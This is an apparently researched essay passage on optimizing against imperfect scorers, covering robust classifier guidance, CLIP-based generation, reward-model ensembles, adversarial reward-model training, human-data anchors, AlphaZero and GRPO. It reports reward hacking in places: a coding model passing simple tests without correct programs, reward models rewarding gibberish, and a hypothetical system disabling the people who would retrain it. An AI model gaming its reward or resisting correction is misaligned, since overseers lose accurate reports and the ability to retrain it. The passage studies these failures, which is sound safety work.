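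Following an ordinary classifier's gradient mostly changes faint patterns in an image and produces something like static, while following a robust classifier's gradient changes visible features such as a bird's beak. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported this property, called perceptually aligned gradients, in 2019. Averaging a classifier's output over random noise produces a weaker form of it, so adversarial training isn't the only source.

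Madry's team saw the same effect in a robust classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy held up until the changes were large, and by then the attack was erasing part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. But some of the changes still looked like pixel noise, and the team warned that attacks using second derivatives, or no gradients at all, could succeed.

### Guiding diffusion with a robust classifier

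In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used robust classifiers to generate basic images, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurry pictures. Kawar, Ganz and Elad combined a robust classifier with a diffusion prior in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*.

They argue that ordinary training doesn't constrain the gradients that guidance uses. The loss depends on the classifier's outputs at the training images, and a 2020 proof they cite shows that the classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without altering the loss or accuracy. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x) to a log-probability changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Under adversarial training, a change in the gradients changes the attack, which changes the loss.

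A robust classifier trained on clean photographs wouldn't suit diffusion, so Kawar and colleagues added diffusion noise to each training image before attacking it. The attack took at most seven steps and could move the noisy image a total distance of up to 0.5. It stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because a full attack on top of heavy noise can overwhelm a classifier early in training.

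These are the results for a class-conditional diffusion model on 128-pixel ImageNet images:

| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

They also showed people 200 pairs of images, with both images in a pair made from the same starting noise and label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the image made with the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the one made with the ordinary classifier, and the rest were for no difference. The robust classifier's image won a majority in 61.5% of pairs and lost in 31.5%.

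The gain is small, and part of it may come from stronger guidance. Each classifier ran at its best weight, which was 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one, and a larger weight usually raises precision and lowers recall, as happened here. But Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1, so the robust classifier's gradients may be closer to the correct ones. Both classifiers used the same diffusion prior, which was already correcting many of the ordinary classifier's mistakes.

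### CLIP without a generator

Removing the generator is a harder test of the scorer. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder adversarially. The attack altered each image to lower its similarity to its own caption, and training then raised the similarity again. The changes averaged only about 1/255 of the brightness range per colour value, because the aim was to align CLIP's gradients and larger attacks might have erased what it had learned.

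The fine-tuned model, CLIPAG, could then generate pictures from a caption by adjusting pixels directly. It also improved VQGAN-CLIP's images. The clearest comparison used CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings by adjusting curves to raise CLIP's score. When the score was not averaged over altered copies of the drawing, ordinary CLIP produced nothing meaningful, while CLIPAG produced drawings that matched the text.

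CLIPAG's pictures often looked unrealistic, and they still depended heavily on that averaging. One likely reason is that its training targeted the wrong kind of error. It taught CLIP not to underrate a good image after a tiny change, whereas an optimizer exploits bad images that CLIP overrates. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added training against overrated images:

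1. Starting from random pixels, the computer adjusts an image to raise the current CLIP's similarity to a caption.
2. Training raises the caption's similarity to its real photograph and lowers its similarity to the optimized image.
3. The process repeats with new captions for 20,000 steps, alongside the adversarial training used for CLIPAG.

They call the result CLIP-JEM. It is an energy-based model, meaning that it treats exp(similarity) as an unnormalized probability for each pair of image and caption. The table compares two of its smaller versions with CLIPAG and with models built to generate images, all on a standard set of captioned photographs:

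| Model | Parameters (millions) | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, large | 200 | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, vision transformer | 88 | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, convolutional | 88 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| NÜWA (generator) | 870 | 12.9 | 34.3 |
| GLIDE (generator) | 6,000 | 12.2 | – |

The smaller CLIP-JEM models produce images far better than static, but their FID is about three to six times GLIDE's. The version with the highest CLIP similarity also has the worst FID in the table, so a high score doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. CLIP-JEM does better at matching complicated captions. Ganz and Elad report that it beat Stable Diffusion 2 on a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes.

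CLIP-JEM can work without a separate prior partly because its training builds one into the scorer. The scorer is trained to rate real photographs above its own optimized images, so it has to learn what real photographs look like, much as a GAN's discriminator does. Defenders of the face analogy had this kind of retraining in mind when they called a frozen discriminator an unfair test. It made the images from pixel optimization much more realistic, but not as realistic as those from a good generator.

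### When people make the same mistake

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested whether people share the errors that robust classifiers still make. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, they trained classifiers to resist image changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then optimized changes of up to 30 to alter the classifiers' answers. For scale, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers. Random changes of size 30 did not affect their answers.

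A change of 30 alters each colour value by roughly 20/255, more than twice the usual cap for adversarial examples, so it is visible. But it is small compared with the difference between a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. The robust classifiers had learned enough about human vision to identify small changes that alter what people see.

If a picture only has to look like a cat, a scorer that fails only where people fail is nearly as good as asking people. That isn't good enough when the output has to be correct, because a scorer that copied people's judgements exactly would also approve the same wrong answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people's approval of wrong answers rose when a language model was tuned for approval. People rarely meet inputs designed to mislead them in daily life, but an optimizer searches for such inputs.

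People can also correct a hasty judgement, and someone who looked at Gaziv's pictures for a minute might answer differently. A scorer trained on careful judgements would therefore be harder to exploit than one trained on quick ones, but each label would cost more.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that rate the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their ratings in three ways. These invented ratings show how the rules differ:

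| Response | Five ratings | Average | Lowest rating | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Exploit of one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Exploit of all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging lets one badly wrong model determine the outcome. The other two rules are conservative and reject exploits of a single model's error, but no rule can reject an error that all five models share.

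Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to measure true quality. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimization under either conservative rule up to n = 12,500, the largest they could run. Averaging still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. In the main test, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

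In their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, at 0.2, and quality fell considerably. Within 3,000 training steps, the ensemble therefore needed a much weaker tie to the base policy, but it still needed some tie.

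Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so developers can combine these remedies. However, all five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably shared many errors. According to the title of a paper cited in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

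### Reward models trained on their own exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, adapted adversarial training to text. An attacker can change each pixel of an image slightly and assume that the label stays the same, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The team therefore trained a second language model, the adversary, to write whole responses that a target reward model overrates.

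The adversary's reward is the target's rating minus a multiple of another reward model's rating, as long as the target rates the response above the base policy's average for that prompt. It therefore looks for responses that the target rates highly and the other model rates very low. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. These models gave high ratings to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

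Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the target reward model scored the response above average and a gold reward model scored it far below ordinary responses. The adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while tuning a policy against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on only about 1%. An optimizer that searched for severe exploits therefore found them easily, but ordinary tuning seldom reached them in that time.

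To repair the reward model, they added about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, the preferred response was an ordinary one that the target rated above average, and the rejected response came from the adversary. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Developers could tune a policy against the repaired models for three times as many steps as against conventional ones before reward hacking appeared.

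That delay is useful, and it shows that the repair helps with more than the attack used in training. But the method mostly fixes errors that a prior already makes unlikely. The correlation between the gold score and disagreement between two reward models was −0.05 for ordinary responses sampled from the base policy and −0.70 for the adversary's responses. Disagreement is thus good for detecting garbled or bizarre text but poor for finding fluent wrong answers. The caution penalty of Yu and colleagues also targets unusual answers, so combining it with adversarial training might leave many of the same convincing errors in place.

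### Can developers train the errors away?

In 2018, Yudkowsky told Christiano that no realistic amount of computing power would remove errors on typical-looking inputs. He didn't expect anyone to have a competitive training method without such errors by the time people were trying to build general AI, though he said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of adversarial training, a billion dollars if Goodfellow said he could use it productively. He added that a system under strong optimization produces unusual inputs for itself, since any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one.

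Christiano thought that adversarial training could probably remove such errors, but only with a larger network, and so more data, than it takes to classify most ordinary images correctly. He agreed that a model trained only on normal inputs can't be expected to perform well on strange ones, so he proposed continuing to train on the strange inputs the system generates, as CLIP-JEM does with its own optimized images.

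In Christiano's view, the harder problem is an error that nobody can correct afterwards, such as a system disabling the people who would retrain it. He hoped to train models to stay well clear of such actions, which doesn't require them to match human judgement exactly everywhere else. Another participant doubted that this could be separated from the rest of the task, because when an AI is doing something as large as preventing a nuclear war, many small errors in the same direction can add up to a catastrophe.

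Later evidence is mixed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that better training that uses more compute may reduce the errors, since the robust networks in Gaziv's experiment came so close to human perception. A commenter adds that larger vision models rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. In one comparison, the shape share was 87% for a network with 22 billion parameters and 96% for people. But another commenter notes that KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, still loses to adversarial opponents. Self-play trains a system on the positions it happens to produce, which is different from searching for the positions that defeat it.

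Wei Dai, commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, suspects that adversarial training patches particular symptoms. He also argues that it needs a list of the attacks to defend against and a correct label for each, both of which may be missing for an AI that plans in the world. For images, developers choose a maximum change, but there is no obvious limit on the situations that a very capable optimizer might bring about. A slightly altered photograph keeps its old label, but a new plan may not be as good as a similar old one. Asking people to label each plan would be slow and expensive, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

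The labelling problem already arises in reward-model training. Bukharin and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by treating the adversary's response as worse whenever the two reward models disagreed enough. This works when the response is missing its punctuation, but if the response is an unusual correct answer that the other reward model underrates, it trains the repaired model to reject that answer.

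## Can optimization anchored to human data reach superhuman results safely?

An answer unlike anything in the human data may be a mistake, or it may be better than anything people have produced. A generative prior gives both kinds of answer low probability, so an optimizer looking for the better ones has to search regions that also contain some of the scorer's worst errors.

### The trade-off in numbers

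Suppose a base policy trained on human work produces an answer better than any expert's once in 10,000 attempts. Once in 100,000 attempts it produces a harmful answer, which the scorer wrongly rates highest of all. Best-of-n sampling then returns:

| n | Superhuman answer | Harmful answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 1.0% | 89.6% |
| 10,000 | 57.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
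| 24,000 | 71.5% | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.01% |

When the harmful answer is 10 times rarer than the superhuman one, no value of n returns the superhuman answer more than 71.5% of the time. That maximum would be 99.2% if the harmful answer were 1,000 times rarer, and 25% if the two were equally rare. In the 10-times case, a quantilizer that samples from the top 0.011% does better, with 90.9% superhuman answers and 9.1% harmful ones, but the designer has to know where to put the threshold.

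Developers rarely know these rates. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once, they would have to draw about 300,000 samples, and someone would have to recognize it as harmful.

### Reasons for optimism

A generative model can produce things its training data don't contain. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows an astronaut and one in 1,000 shows a horse. If the two were independent, one image in 10 million would show both, and a smaller collection might have none. Given a caption that mentions both, the model can still produce the combination often, because it has learned each part well. Some good scientific ideas may also be unusual combinations of familiar parts.

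Rare outputs can also be much better than typical ones. If quality follows a bell curve, the best answer in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. But sampling whole answers becomes impractical when a task needs many unusual choices in a row.

Developers can get further by moving the anchor. *BOND* (2024) describes a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor policy, moves the anchor toward the trained policy, and repeats. The rounds compound, as they do in repeated distillation of best-of-n outputs, so 14 rounds match best-of-16,384 sampling from the original anchor. In the paper's experiments, the score soon levelled off when the anchor stayed fixed but kept rising when the anchor moved. Google used a version of this method to tune its open Gemma 1.1 models.

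### Reasons for doubt

In the example above, the same 14 rounds would return the harmful answer 15% of the time, and 20 rounds would return it almost always. *BOND*'s moving-anchor runs produced essentially the same curve of score against divergence from the original policy as the fixed-anchor runs. Moving the anchor therefore reduced the compute needed to get further along the curve, but it didn't make any point on the curve safer.

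Keeping the anchor fixed has the opposite problem, because it penalizes rare outputs whether they are good or exploits. Under the tilted distribution with λ = 1, a new plan that the prior makes a million times rarer than the usual one has to score 13.8 points higher to become as likely. This penalty is the same whether people never thought of the plan or rejected it as dangerous. It is also only as accurate as the prior's estimate of a very small probability, a weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in models of trusted people.

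### Steering toward something the generator never saw

One way to test how far a prior extends is to remove something from the training data and then try to steer the generator to produce it. A LessWrong commenter predicted that a diffusion model trained without faces would produce few good faces, if any, under classifier guidance.

In a small-scale test, *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model only on goldfish and tiger sharks. It then steered the model with a classifier covering all of ImageNet's classes, pushing each image toward one of the two fish and, equally strongly, toward a class absent from the diffusion model's training data. The images still showed fish, but steering toward a baguette made the fish oblong, and steering toward other classes put hay or snow in the background. The push toward a fish class helped keep the images fish, so the test doesn't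 show what guidance toward the baguette alone would do.

Cywiński and colleagues used this limit to help a classifier learn new classes without forgetting old ones. They steered the generator to produce images of old classes that slightly resemble new ones, which are useful training data for this purpose. On 100 ImageNet classes learned in five stages, final accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 23.9% when they generated the old classes without steering.

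Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, trained a generator on simple pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, so they could control exactly what the training data contained. When they removed every picture with a square in front, leaving squares only behind other shapes, the generator failed to produce a red triangle behind a green square. Adding a learned vector to its encoding of the prompt made more than half the images correct. In some other tests with a shape or colour missing from one position, every method had a success rate close to zero. Success also fell sharply once a concept appeared in fewer than about 1% of the training pictures.

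The vector was learned from example pictures of the missing combination, so the steering supplied information that the training data lacked. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues note that such examples may be hard to get in practice. For a superhuman result, there would be no human examples.

More training on the same data may not be enough either. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), a diffusion model was trained on photographs of faces that showed only three of the four combinations of two attributes. After two million training steps, it still hadn't fully learned to produce the fourth, and its outputs were biased toward the combinations it had seen.

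Steering works much better when it supplies a lot of accurate information. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, hid 70% of the pixels in photographs of faces and restored them with a diffusion model trained on bedrooms. They adjusted the model's starting noise until its output matched the visible pixels. The restored faces were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model trained on faces, at 32.8 against 33.8 decibels on a standard measure. Bedrooms and faces have similar small-scale structure, such as how quickly colours change from one pixel to the next, and the visible pixels supplied the rest.

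When Jia and colleagues instead removed a large square from a picture of a church, a model trained on faces filled it with something face-like. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that a face-trained model could likewise put a human face into the missing part of a cat picture. *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) found that guidance with a prior trained on cats stuck too closely to that prior on pictures of dogs or wild animals.

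The amount of evidence explains much of the difference. With 70% of the pixels hidden, a 256-pixel colour image still has about 59,000 known values. If each provided just 0.001 nats of evidence for the true picture, together they would provide 59 nats, enough to overcome a prior that made the true picture 10²⁵ times less likely than an alternative. Enlarging a 16-pixel image to 256 pixels starts from only 768 values, which would provide 0.77 nats at the same rate. The visible pixels are also accurate apart from some noise, so matching them more closely mostly improves the result. A classifier gives far less information about an image, and some of it may be wrong.

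Another option is to add a few examples and retrain. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained an image generator on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings and drawings, then fine-tuned it on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. Participants judging how well images matched an artist's style preferred the fine-tuned model's results 76.2% of the time over those of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. But they preferred them only 31.5% of the time when Stable Diffusion used a stronger method that copies style from a reference image. That method worked poorly on the photo-trained generator, with a style score of 0.22 against 0.47 on Stable Diffusion.

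Ren and colleagues' filter left some kind of artwork in about 0.7% of the remaining images, mostly sculptures and logos, but they found no paintings in a sample of 10,000.

These results support a weaker version of the commenter's prediction. Steering can sometimes recombine what a generator has already learned, but new content has required either examples or many accurate measurements. None of these studies removed faces from a broad image collection and then tried to restore them using only a classifier. The closest case is OpenAI's small image model, which was trained without pictures of people and did not produce good faces under CLIP guidance.

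### Designing proteins without new measurements

Protein designers face the same trade-off, but they can test the final designs in a laboratory. In offline design, a laboratory measures a property, such as brightness, for some variants of a protein. Researchers train a scorer on those measurements, then search for sequences that score highly without taking more measurements. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences for a protein 100 amino acids long, and almost none would fold into a working shape. The scorer's training data include few of these failures, so an unrestricted search can easily find sequences that score well but don't work.

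Designers therefore add a model trained on natural proteins. This prior is unusually well suited because evolution has already eliminated most sequences that don't work. In 2021, George Church's laboratory at Harvard reported that such a model, plus measurements of only 24 variants, was enough to guide a computer search through ten million sequences. The search could change only a limited number of amino acids. The best designs from a single round were about as active as proteins from earlier efforts that had tested far more variants.

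How far to stray from nature depends on whether anyone tests the designs. In this invented example, each mutation adds 0.3 to a protein's brightness, which starts at 1, and leaves it an 85% chance of still folding:

| Mutations | Chance that a design folds | Brightness if it folds | Average brightness, untested | Chance that at least one of 100 folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 1.9 | 1.17 | over 99.9% |
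| 10 | 20% | 4 | 0.79 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 7 | 0.27 | 98% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 10 | 0.08 | 54% |

With the same prior and scorer, a designer who has to use a design untested should stop at about three mutations, while one who can test 100 designs and discard the failures should go to 20 or more, even though most of those designs are useless. Testing lets the designer tolerate less reliable designs, provided that a failed design does no harm.

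New measurements also make it safer to move the anchor. Guo and colleagues prove that, when the objective has a single peak, their retraining method approaches it, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/K after K rounds. Every round requires the gradient of the objective at newly generated samples. A laboratory that measured each new batch would supply this kind of information, while an offline designer would still be relying on the old scorer.

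### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go gives the clearest comparison between a system that started from human data and one that didn't. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, began with a network trained on about 30 million positions from human games. The network predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then used it to guide a search that simulated many continuations of the game. At each position the search picked the move with the highest value of

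Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's estimated value so far, and P is the probability that the human-trained network gives the move. N is the number of simulations from this position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant.

The second term is a bonus for moves that people would play, and it shrinks as the search gathers evidence. With c = 1 and a million simulations, a popular move with P = 0.3 that the search has already tried 500,000 times gets a bonus of 0.0006, while an untried move with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.1. The search will therefore try the unlikely move unless the popular move's estimated value is at least 0.1 higher. If the unlikely move then does well, the search keeps returning to it because of its results. A KL penalty on an unlikely move, by contrast, stays the same however much evidence there is that the move is good.

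The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee. Its network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong. DeepMind had also used self-play to train a stronger version of the network, but the search worked better with the version that imitated people, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

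In 2017, DeepMind dropped the human games that had given AlphaGo a head start. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 version 100–0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was the stronger player within a day. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi and beat leading programs in both.

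AlphaZero still has a prior, but the prior comes from its own play. The search improves on the network's moves, training teaches the network to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. This anchor moves and could in principle drift anywhere. It drifted toward better play because the rules determine who won every game, so false progress eventually shows up as losses. But the network's estimates of unfinished games are learned, and KataGo's losses to adversarial opponents show that self-play leaves some errors in such estimates.

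Go has another advantage. Somebody wins every game, even between two random players, so learning can start from scratch. An attempt to prove a hard theorem usually fails, and even many failures give little indication of what to try next.

### How current reasoning models are trained

Developers train reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, largely on problems where a program can check the answer. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question:

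1. The model writes a group of responses, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. The computer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. Training makes responses with positive results more probable and the others less probable.

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

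*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the two restraints in the original method. A KL penalty ties the model to a fixed reference, usually the model before this training. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, between one batch of responses and the next. Clipping does not limit the total change over many batches. A token that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and rises by 20% with each batch reaches about 91% after 50 batches.

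The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers also use the KL penalty when training on checkable answers without a reward model. Published practice varies, so it is too simple to say that developers have generally dropped the penalty in this setting. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on one of its models, says that the best strength depends on the subject and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets the penalty to zero for simplicity and cites three other recent papers that do the same. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that use tools while they reason, also sets it to zero, while *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, keeps it.

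*ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to help with scientific peer review, where no program can check whether a review is right. It keeps a penalty with a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. This fits the idea that developers need the anchor more when the reward is easier to exploit, but one paper is weak evidence, and companies that don't publish their methods may do something different.

The penalty can also serve a purpose unrelated to human data. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty in controlled experiments where the reward came only at the end of a task. The networks started from scratch, so there was no pretrained model to stay near. The penalty instead kept each network close to its own recent version, and so to the policy that had generated its training data.

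Even with no penalty, training a reasoning model depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08%. When all eight responses fail, they get the same reward, so the update is zero. Pretraining on human text matters here mainly because it makes the first correct answers common enough to find.

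### When a program can check the answer exactly

Lean, a program that mathematicians use to check proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it leaves almost nothing to exploit. If an exact check rejected the harmful answer in the earlier example, best-of-100,000 would return the superhuman answer more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 36.8% with the flawed scorer. Drawing more samples could only raise that probability. Staying close to human data would still save computing time, but it would no longer be needed to keep the optimizer from exploiting the scorer's errors.

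However, the checker must be almost exact, and harder problems require greater accuracy. Suppose a system keeps generating attempts until the checker accepts one, and the checker wrongly accepts one attempt in a million. If the system finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, 99% of accepted answers are correct, but that falls to 1% if it finds one only once in 100 million attempts. A checker that works well on school mathematics could therefore mislead developers about superhuman work.

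Many automatic checks also verify less than they appear to. Checking only the final number against the answer key gives full credit to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Wen and colleagues' coding model learned to pass two simple tests without writing more correct programs. Even a perfect proof checker only establishes that the proof is valid for the formal statement. If someone translates a theorem into Lean with contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a worthless proof. A person still has to read the statement, although it is usually much shorter than the proof.

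### When people judge the result, and when they can't

Many tasks have no exact check, but people can judge the result afterwards, for example by testing a protein, looking at a picture or running a program for a month. In these tasks, the prior raises the share of attempts worth testing and removes many strange failures. Developers can then correct the scorer with the test results and move the anchor toward outputs that passed. They can go beyond the human data step by step, as long as they test each new range of outputs before relying on it. This approach fails if a single failure could be unrecoverable, or if judges are so hurried that they miss convincing errors.

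For some tasks, nobody can judge the result in time to correct the scorer. A government might ask an AI system for a 50-year economic plan, or a company might ask for a research strategy whose effects no one there understands. Nobody can then tell a superhuman plan from a harmful one that the scorer overrates. The anchor is one of the few protections left, and it works best at small n. In the earlier example, best-of-100 returns the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the superhuman one 1% of the time. Raising n to get more superhuman answers also raises the harmful share almost in proportion.
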